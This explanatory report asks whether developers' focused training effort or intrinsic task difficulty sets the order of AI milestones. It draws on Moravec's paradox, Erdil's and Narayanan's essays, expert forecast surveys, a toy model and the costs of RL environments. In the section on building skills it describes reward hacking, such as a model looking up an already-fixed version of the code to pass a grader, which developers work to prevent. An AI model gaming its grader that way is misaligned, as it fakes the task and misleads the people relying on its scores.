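# Whether focused training effort or intrinsic difficulty sets the order of AI milestones

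## What effort, difficulty and the order of milestones mean

An AI milestone is a stated level of performance on a stated task, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. The order in which AI systems have reached such milestones does not match how hard people find the tasks. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored full marks on the olympiad's problems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants did (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 out of 42 points the year before (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026).

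Robots have progressed more slowly at housework. No robot can reliably sort, wash, dry and fold a basket of laundry, as Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). The robot maker Figure claimed in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in homes new to them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Some San Francisco residents can already hire a cleaning robot for $30 an hour, but experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption to take years.

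Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the claim that what people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, restated it in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), saying that robots can perform acrobatics that are very difficult for people but still have great difficulty picking up a Coke can.

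The paradox describes the order of milestones without explaining it. One explanation is that AI systems succeeded early at mathematics and programming contests because developers focused on them. Another is that these contests were always easier for machines, which would have succeeded early no matter who had tried. A third is that developers focus on, and succeed at, tasks where a verifier (a procedure such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker) can easily determine whether an answer is right. Which explanation is correct matters for forecasts, especially the forecast that AI systems will automate AI research before most other work. If developers can reach a milestone much sooner by focusing on it, the difficulty of research is a poor guide to when AI systems will automate it.

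### Milestones, effort and two kinds of difficulty

When a milestone counts as reached depends on how it is worded. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, report that robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients, with 99% of them up to standard, while no company had deployed a robot to fold the full range of ordinary clothes. By this account, robots already "fold laundry for paying customers" but do not yet "fold a family's laundry". Any claim about the order of milestones therefore needs to specify the task, the pass mark and the conditions for each, such as the time allowed and whether people may help.

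Effort is the compute, data, money and researchers' time that developers spend on a particular skill. A developer could measure it by counting processor-hours, training problems and salaries, and developers occasionally publish some of this information. Physical Intelligence, for example, reported collecting under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks in one set of robot demonstrations. Developers of large language models seldom break their spending down by skill, so outsiders have to infer it from results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared each model's score on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with the score predicted from its overall capability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses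 images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things. It is weak because the same pattern would appear if one developer's general training method happened to suit code.

Difficulty has two meanings here. Difficulty for current methods is the effort a task needs with the training methods now in use, so a new method can change it. Intrinsic difficulty is the effort a task would need under any method, no matter who tried or how much they wanted to succeed. A new method lowered the first kind of difficulty for many language tasks without changing the tasks themselves. Specialised systems led on these tasks until models trained to predict the next word of web text overtook them. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks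 AI progress, describes this change in passing.

Nobody can measure intrinsic difficulty directly, because it depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. A common stand-in is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on software and machine-learning tasks that ran from one second to many hours. They then estimated each AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Their equation is

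p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives one half at zero. Because t comes from people alone, developers cannot shift it by training on the task.

Human time accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success (R² of about 0.8). But Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of equal human time vary widely in difficulty for models, and that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those set in a changing environment. Human time also depends on who does the task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. These findings all concern software, and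 human time is a far worse guide for comparing tasks as different as proving a theorem and folding shirts.

Difficulty for current methods is easier to get at, since researchers can estimate it from the models' own results. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b reflects how far the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The trouble, for anyone who wants to compare effort with difficulty, is that D_b absorbs effort. If every developer trains hard on contest problems, scores on those problems rise and the estimated difficulty comes out lower. A low D_b may therefore mean that a task was easy or that developers worked at it.

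### How developers improve a model

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more likely. The text covers most things people write about, so the model improves at many skills. Pretraining is the main form of general training, which is training meant to improve many skills at once, although developers can favour particular skills by adding more code or mathematics to the text.

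Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response for the model to imitate. This training is still general if the examples cover thousands of kinds of request, but it is targeted if the developer has chosen the problems, data or rewards to raise one particular skill, as with a set of contest solutions. Robotics companies combine general and targeted training. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a broadly pretrained model. Developers still fine-tune on data from the task itself to get the best results on such tasks.

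Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not require worked solutions. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Someone has to choose the problems and build the verifier, so the method is well suited to targeting particular capabilities. If the model never solves a problem, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method works best on problems the model already solves occasionally.

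Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, through longer reasoning or many attempts, rather than during training. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can help the model reach a threshold it would otherwise miss. The Straits Times reported that Google's system spent two to three days on the problems when it reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 olympiad. Comparing the dates of two milestones is unfair if one allowed days of computation per answer and the other allowed seconds.

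### A toy model of the order

The model in this part is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let G(t) be general capability at time t, S_i(t) the gain on task i from targeted training, and D_i the difficulty of task i for current methods. Task i falls, meaning that AI systems reach the milestone, when

G(t) + S_i(t) ≥ D_i

for the first time. This keeps the comparison of capability with difficulty that Ho and colleagues use and adds a term for training aimed at one task.

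Suppose that G starts at zero and rises 10 points a year. Task A has a difficulty of 30, and nobody targets it. Task B has a difficulty of 45. General progress alone solves A after 3 years and B after 4.5. If targeted training adds another 10 points a year on B, without limit, performance on B rises 20 points a year and B is solved after 2.25 years, before A. If targeting can add only 10 points in total, B is solved when G reaches 35, which takes 3.5 years, so A comes first. The table adds a case with a late start and a case with transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

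| Training aimed at B | A falls after | B falls after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 points a year, no limit | 3 years | 2.25 years |
| 10 points a year, at most 10 in all | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 points a year, no limit, starting after 2 years | 3 years | 3.25 years |
| 10 points a year, no limit, half of each gain transferring to A | 2 years | 2.25 years |

A general condition lies behind these results. At the moment B falls, G equals D_B − S_B. For A to be still standing at that moment, G + S_A must be less than D_A. Putting the two together gives

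S_B − S_A > D_B − D_A

so effort reverses the order only when the difference in targeted gains exceeds the difference in difficulty. The gap in difficulty here is 15 points. Unlimited targeting has given B 22.5 points by the time it falls, which is enough. A ceiling of 10 points is never enough, however long developers keep at it or however much they spend. Timing counts as well, because a gain that arrives after A has fallen cannot change which came first. And transfer works against reversal: in this example, if more than a third of B's targeted gain carries over to A, then A falls first after all.

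Real capability does not come in equal points. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which each added unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. The condition above would still hold if the scale's zero or unit changed, since both sides would change together. On a scale that stretches unevenly, though, a 10-point gain near the bottom and a 10-point gap near the top stand for different amounts of capability, so comparing them directly can mislead.

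### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Developers choose targets that they expect to hit, so effort and success would go together even if effort mattered little. Suppose that four tasks have difficulties of 22, 24, 40 and 50, and that G again rises 10 points a year. After two years, developers target the two nearest tasks and immediately gain one extra point of capability on each. Those tasks are solved after 2.1 and 2.3 years, and the neglected ones after 4 and 5. Someone comparing effort with outcomes would see that both targeted tasks were solved within four months of the decision to target them, while the others took at least two years from that date. Yet the effort brought each targeted milestone forward by only about five weeks.

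Choice of target can also bias the comparison the other way. Companies put money into driving and household robots because success would be worth a great deal. When a hard task is solved late after heavy spending, effort looks useless, even if the task would have taken longer without the money. The tasks that people discuss are also not a fair sample. Kwa and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often select tasks that current models fail, and skills that models learned easily may never have had a benchmark.

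General capability is hard to tell apart from targeted work. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds as for benchmarks of the same kind. Part of this correlation comes from progress over time, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. The rest could come from a single underlying ability, but the essay on "Claudiness" raises the possibility that developers produce the same pattern by working on many unrelated abilities at once. In that case, what looks like G is many S terms combined, and the "untargeted" task A in the toy model may hardly exist in practice.

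Economists of AI progress face a similar problem, because training compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues compared models within families that shared a training recipe, so that compute could vary while the algorithms stayed the same. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range ran from no fall at all to fiftyfold. The nearest equivalent for milestones is to find cases where effort was heavy, late or absent for reasons that had little to do with the prospects of success. Few such cases exist, and they differ from one another in more than effort.

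People disagree about the order of milestones on four points. The first is how large targeted gains are, and in particular whether they run out early, as in the case with a ceiling. The second is how widely difficulties spread, since a gain just large enough to reorder two tasks 5 points apart won't reorder two tasks 100 points apart. The third is transfer, because training that improves other tasks almost as much as its target barely changes the order. The fourth is why developers directed effort where they did. If they picked contests for prestige or revenue, early success there is good evidence that effort works. If they picked contests that already looked winnable, it is much weaker evidence. If easy checking both attracted the effort and made it effective, then effort and success share a cause.

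## The view that intrinsic difficulty sets the order

According to this view, tasks differ so much in intrinsic difficulty that developers' choice of focus hardly affects the order in which AI masters them. AI would have mastered contest mathematics before housework even if every company had worked on housework first. In the toy model, this means that the gaps in difficulty between tasks are far larger than any gain from targeted training. Nobody can measure intrinsic difficulty directly, so proponents need indirect evidence. The best-known argument draws it from the evolution of the human brain.

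### Moravec's argument from evolution

Hans Moravec made this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved much earlier than reasoning. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quotes the main passage, in which Moravec credits the sensory and motor parts of the brain with "a billion years of experience" of the world and guesses that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. He concludes that reasoning is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and that people find it hard because they have not yet mastered it.

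On this view, natural selection has refined old skills, such as seeing and moving, far more than new ones, such as reasoning, because it keeps small improvements over many generations. People therefore see and move extremely well but reason rather badly. Building a machine that matches people at reasoning is easier than building one that matches them at seeing or moving, because the engineer has much less refinement to reproduce.

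Moravec's argument applies to milestones that compare machines with people. Folding laundry as well as a shop assistant is a high bar because the assistant's hands and eyes evolved over a very long time, while multiplying ten-digit numbers faster than a person is a low one. Part of the difficulty Moravec describes comes from the human standard and would disappear under a different one, such as folding one kind of towel at any speed.

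The argument also treats the time evolution took as a guide to the effort any other method would need. That is a large assumption, since engineers may have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) accepts the core of Moravec's explanation but argues that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for computers. He points out that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information with one another much faster than people do. He tries to identify which human skills rely on highly optimised algorithms, starting with what evolution could have optimised.

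The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each one stores about as much as one parameter of an artificial neural network, the brain holds around 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, so it can't specify the strength of each connection. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's architecture, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest during their lifetime.

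He then estimates how much computation that learning takes. The brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, which gives

10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 to 10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 operations.

According to Erdil, leading AI systems already matched or exceeded the brain in computation by late 2024 and had been trained on much more data. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. The brain must therefore have better algorithms for some tasks, but not for all of them, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

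Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest in skills that meet two criteria. The skill must be old enough for natural selection to have had time to improve it, and being better at it must have strongly affected survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both criteria. Basic communication is old, but it faced little selection pressure, because a good communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly. General reasoning is too recent. Erdil admits he is also assuming that better designs existed for evolution to find, since extra time can't improve a design that is already optimal.

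This account also explains why the paradox is surprising. Erdil thinks that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the typical one. Heavy selection for walking has left little variation, so nearly everyone walks well and walking looks easy. Mathematical research looks hard because some people are many times more productive than others. He therefore predicts that the larger the gap between the median person and the best people, given equal training time, the earlier AI systems should automate the task.

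The rule leads him to a definite order. He expects AI systems to automate the following work, wholly or partly, before most other work:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research;
- software engineering;
- novels, music and digital art;
- large parts of senior management, although he expects people to keep the jobs for social and legal reasons.

Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work needs dexterity. A job does not come later just because it is done in person. He mentions teachers and pharmacists, who work in person but do not need complex motor skills.

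One commenter on the essay objected to the rule on the grounds that people also vary hugely in physical skill, as Olympic gymnasts show. Another replied that evolution didn't select for gymnastics, and compared walking with chess. A person who walks a marathon takes about 4.5 times as long as the fastest runner, but a typical player given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best chess players. This comparison supports the rule for old physical skills, but it does less to support it for tasks that everyone performs perfectly. Nearly all adults can play tic-tac-toe without losing, so the gap between the median and the best is close to zero, yet a short program can play it perfectly. Erdil himself says the rule doesn't always work well and should count as one signal among several.

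Erdil's order depends on training data as well as intrinsic difficulty. He expects earlier automation where AI systems can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He says developers can create missing data by paying people or by generating it artificially, which this report counts as effort. On his view, developers could change the order among skills of similar evolutionary age, such as programming and management, but the gap between programming and plumbing would remain hard to close.

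### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan rejects both Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary explanation for it. He writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox, although researchers repeat it as fact. A test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. The problem is choosing the sample. He argues that researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking of tasks that interest them, and that these come from only half of the possible range.

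| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; identifying hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract no attention, since programmers solve thousands of them every day. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because nobody makes progress on them. Soccer is interesting because people prove that it can be done, and web search because machines extend what people can do. Companies invest heavily in making web search faster and cheaper.

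A made-up example shows how strong the resulting distortion can be. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for AI. The two kinds of difficulty then have a correlation of +0.6, so a task that is hard for people is usually hard for AI as well. If researchers ignore the 80 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 20 is −1, because each of those tasks is easy for one and hard for the other. The researchers could then sincerely report Moravec's paradox, even though the opposite is true across all 100 tasks.

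This is a good argument against the general claim that human and AI difficulty run in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that effort explains the order of milestones. The view that intrinsic difficulty sets the order requires tasks to differ in how hard they are for machines. It does not require that difficulty to correlate with how hard people find them. Narayanan's own table sorts tasks by how hard they are for AI. Researchers took an interest in both web search and soccer, so interest alone can't explain why machines are good at one and bad at the other. Narayanan's description of the paradox as a statement about what researchers find worthwhile to work on explains which tasks people talk about, but not whether working harder on soccer would have moved it ahead of web search.

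Narayanan's alternatives to the evolutionary explanation are also mostly features of tasks. Moravec took the symbolic reasoning programs of the 1970s, which could plan how to stack blocks, as evidence that reasoning is easy for machines. Narayanan replies that these programs worked only in closed domains, which are narrow and have fully specified rules, as chess does. They failed in open domains, where a problem may require common sense or facts that no one wrote down. He also suggests that AI systems may lack verifiers in some fields. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but no procedure can judge millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. In medicine, gaps in human knowledge may limit AI.

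These are all differences in how hard tasks are for current methods, and the point about verifiers belongs to the explanation based on checkable answers. Narayanan's essay therefore supports the claim that difficulty depends on more than a skill's age better than it supports the claim that effort sets the order.

Narayanan's criticism of the evolutionary argument is more damaging. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, as Moravec acknowledged. Narayanan speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without the older machinery. If so, reasoning appeared quickly because evolution had already produced most of what it needs, and its short history is weak evidence of how much effort it takes from scratch. A defender of Moravec could answer that a language model doesn't start from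 scratch either, because it trains on text by people who can see and move, and may absorb some of what they learned without seeing or moving itself.

The history of computer vision is also evidence against inferring a task's difficulty from its evolutionary history. People once cited vision as a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) sharply improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they did not have the graphics processors and had not thought of using them. Narayanan infers that a similar breakthrough in robotics could happen at any time.

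The example is not clear-cut, though, because Moravec's argument would predict a long wait for better hardware if seeing takes much more computation than playing checkers. His followers were wrong to treat the delay as a permanent feature of the task, since how hard a task was for the methods of 1988 poorly predicted how hard it would be for the methods of 2013.

### Could anyone have forecast the order?

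If difficulty sets the order and experts can perceive difficulty, they should be able to predict which milestones will come first. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the best-known test of this in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 they contacted replied. Each respondent gave forecasts for a few randomly chosen tasks from a set of 32 narrow ones. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

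The survey is unusually useful here because of how its question was worded. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), includes the instruction "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." Respondents were therefore supposed to forecast how difficult tasks would be with the methods of each future year, assuming a high level of effort.

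The table below shows eight of the forecasts. In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged which of the 32 tasks AI systems had publicly achieved. Entries marked "by February 2023" are based on his report, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore 2023), and those achievements may have come earlier. The mathematics entry concerns the Putnam, a contest for university students, but relies on results from a similar contest for younger people, the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed full marks in July 2026.

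| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 3.0 years (2019) | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.6 years (2022) | Not by 2026 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 years (2024) | By February 2023 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 years (2024) | By February 2023 |
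| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years (2024) | Not by February 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | About 11 years (2027) | Not by 2026 |
| Turn a short video into a realistic view of the scene from a new angle | 11.6 years (2028) | By February 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam | 33.8 years (2050) | By 2026, judging by the olympiad |

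Narayanan notes that driverless trucks are already on some roads, but the survey asked about truck driving as a whole occupation. AI Impacts warns against comparing its questions about occupations with its questions about narrow tasks, because an occupation includes many tasks and respondents may not have approached the two sets of questions in the same way.

Without truck driving, the remaining seven milestones form 21 pairs. The evidence shows which milestone came first in 13 of them. Five of those followed the forecast order and eight reversed it. Laundry was forecast to come before transcription, Python, the video task and the Putnam, but all four were reached first. Angry Birds was overtaken in three of the other reversed pairs and LEGO in one. In the eight pairs whose order is unknown, either both milestones came before Levermore checked or the later record is missing. Adding truck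 driving gives ten reversed pairs out of 17 whose order is known. Its forecast date has not passed, but two tasks with later forecasts have already overtaken it.

These counts make the experts look worse than chance, but the eight milestones are not a random sample, since they were chosen to cover a mix of robotics, games, language and mathematics. Counting pairs also ignores the size of the errors. The Putnam forecast was wrong by more than two decades, yet only two of the ten reversed pairs involve it, the ones with laundry and truck driving. Of the other five milestones, three came before it, as forecast, and two have no later record.

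Levermore's analysis of all 32 tasks is more favorable to the experts. He estimated that they had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. When Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He later changed his verdict on two tasks, including the computer game StarCraft, which worsened the experts' score to 0.21.

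The shuffled comparison tests the predicted order because it keeps the same set of forecast dates and changes only which task gets which date. The result suggests that the experts knew something about which tasks would come first. But Levermore tried only one shuffle, and some of his verdicts were judgement calls. He also found that progress had been faster than forecast in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

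Moravec's rule would have corrected some of those errors and added others, because it predicts progress in manual skills better than progress in perception. It correctly puts laundry after the mathematics contest. But it also puts hearing and seeing after the contest, because they are among the oldest human skills, and AI systems could transcribe speech and reconstruct scenes from video before they could match the best young mathematicians.

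### Later rounds of the survey

Respondents to later rounds revised many dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The survey covered 39 tasks and used the same definition of "feasible". Among the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 round, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Between the two rounds, the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

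The forecast for laundry folding slipped. The 2016 respondents expected it by 2022, but the 2023 respondents still placed it within the next ten years. The forecast for mathematics moved earlier. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that machines would routinely prove theorems fit for top journals within 43 years, around 2059, while the 2023 respondents said 22 years, around 2045. They also no longer expected the Putnam to take more than ten years.

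Many of these researchers seem not to have believed Moravec. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home after 17 years, and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper after 19. Asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, which is the reverse of Erdil's order. The surveys therefore mostly test AI researchers' judgement about difficulty, and only indirectly test Moravec's and Erdil's theory of where difficulty comes from. Respondents' choices may also reflect how well they know the complications of their own work.

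Small differences between forecasts deserve little weight. Half of the 2016 respondents named the years by which AI would have a given chance of doing a task. The Putnam came 15 years before publishable theorems in their 50% forecasts but five years after them in their 10% forecasts. Each task went to a different random group, so part of this reversal is probably noise. The framing of a question could shift a date even more. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but of automating all *occupations* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising because the two events are nearly the same.

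The most recent round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, moved the forecast to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who have the best view of where effort is going, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample.

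### What a reversed pair can and cannot show

Suppose the experts forecast task A before task B, but B comes first. The reversal looks the same whether they misjudged how difficult the tasks were or judged the difficulties correctly while developers put much more effort into B.

The toy model shows why. AI first achieves a task when general capability G equals D − S, the task's difficulty minus its targeted gain, so we can infer only that difference from the date. Suppose again that G has risen 10 points a year since 2016, and treat the forecasts as measures of difficulty, which gives 56 points for laundry and 338 for the Putnam. If AI reached the Putnam milestone after ten years, when G was 100, then D − S was 100. The experts may have been right about the difficulty, with targeted training supplying 238 points, or the difficulty may have been only 100, with targeted training supplying nothing,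 and every combination in between fits the date equally well.

The size of the error still matters. If the experts were right about the difficulty of contest mathematics, targeted training has to account for all 238 points, which equal nearly 24 years of general progress. Someone who doubts that training can achieve so much should conclude that the experts overestimated the difficulty.

A late milestone is more informative than an early one. The laundry milestone was still unmet when G reached 100, so D − S was above 100. Targeted training can't normally make a system worse at its target, so S is at least zero and D must be more than 100, well above the 56 points that the experts implied. Within the model, a lack of targeted training can't explain the delay, because general progress alone would have been enough if D were 56. Either the experts underestimated the difficulty of laundry or general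 progress carried over to robots more slowly than they assumed. The second would mean that a single G for all tasks is too simple.

Even this inference has a gap because of how "feasible" was defined. The experts forecast what a leading lab could do if it spent up to a year on the task, whereas Levermore could only record what somebody had publicly done. As he points out, the lack of an achievement doesn't prove that a task was infeasible. If no leading lab had seriously tried to fold laundry by 2022, the forecast for that year could have been correct. By 2026, several robotics companies had tried, so lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the absence of a public success.

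New methods complicate both readings. In 2016, nobody had trained a large language model on much of the web and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions. A forecast of 34 years for the Putnam may have been reasonable for the methods that respondents could imagine. If so, they misjudged how difficult the Putnam would be for later methods, and the reversal is weak evidence about either intrinsic difficulty or the effect of a deliberate push towards contests. The new methods took a great deal of effort to develop, but much of it was not aimed at contests.

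The experts' successes are ambiguous in the same way. They did better than one random shuffle, which fits the view that difficulty is partly visible in advance. But they may also have guessed which problems labs would work on and let this affect their answers, despite being told to ignore it. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about effort other than the milestone dates, such as what developers spent, what they trained on and when they started.

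## The view that effort and incentives set the order

The opposing view holds that AI systems reach milestones in roughly the order in which developers pursue them. The main evidence for it is what companies train their models on. Developers applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming first, so AI systems excelled at contests in those subjects first. On this view, if the same companies had started with bookkeeping, AI systems would have mastered it before winning any olympiad medals.

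In the most defensible version of this view, some tasks are out of reach, but at any given time current methods could handle many tasks that nobody has yet trained a model to do well. Developers have time for only some of these, so their choice decides which ones models learn to do well next. In the toy model, this means that many tasks have similar difficulties and that targeted training quickly adds a large gain, with little transfer to other tasks. This claim goes further than the one in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which is about the tasks researchers find worthwhile rather than what machines end up able to do.

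### How a developer builds a chosen skill

In a 2026 FAQ published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain draw on accounts from 18 people in the industry to describe how companies try to make a model good at a skill such as using spreadsheets.

The developer first collects problems, which can come from textbooks, existing benchmarks or records of how customers use a product. For example, one problem might be to build a spreadsheet table that sums a company's revenue by region.

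Engineers then build a practice environment, the software the model will work in, which here would be a working copy of Excel. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A programming environment is often a snapshot of a project's code with a failing test, and more commonly supports only one task. The quality of environments varies a lot. A researcher at one lab complained that many companies use AI to churn out buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

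Next, the developer hires experts to write the tasks. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, or verifier, that scores the model's attempts. For a spreadsheet task, the grader can compare the finished table with a reference answer. In other fields, the grader may run a test suite, or a second language model may mark the work against a list of criteria. One founder of an environment company said that writing good tasks depends more on knowing the field and prompting well than on knowing machine learning.

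The experts and engineers also have to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of a project's code that already contains the fix. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

The tasks must also be neither too hard nor too easy, for a mathematical reason. Several common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task. In a simple version, the training signal for attempt i is

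A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score of all attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, A_i is zero throughout, so a task the model always passes teaches it as little as one it always fails.

Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to pass at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that passes with probability p passes at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a pass rate of 2%, this is about 73% for 64 attempts and 92% for 128. One interviewee would drop a task once the pass rate reached about 70% and move on to harder ones.

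Developers can still include some tasks that the model never solves at first, because practice on easier tasks may teach it to solve them. If experts can write a series of easier problems leading up to a hard one, a pass rate of zero today doesn't prove that effort would be wasted. But the experts need to know what the easier problems are, and someone has to be able to grade the answers.

The developer then spends compute on the attempts. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that major gains in capability were coming from more reinforcement-learning compute. Where a reliable grader is hard to build, the developer can instead fine-tune the model on one good solution to each task.

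Finally, the developer tests the model, finds what it still gets wrong and orders more tasks. The choice of test can influence what the developer trains the model on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers take inspiration from evaluations when they choose what to train on, because they want a new model's results to look good. If he is right, developers put effort into a skill just because a well-known benchmark measures it.

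### What companies spend, and on what

Barber and Denain collected the following prices from their interviews and from other published estimates.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract with a developer | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
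| Exclusive use of an environment | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Compute to train on one task | About $2,400 |

The compute estimate comes from Mechanize, which builds environments and so has an interest in persuading developers that cheap tasks waste compute. At these prices, 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $5 million, and training on them would cost another $12 million. A leading AI company can easily afford $17 million for a commercially useful skill.

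Total spending is much larger. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may have been higher or lower.

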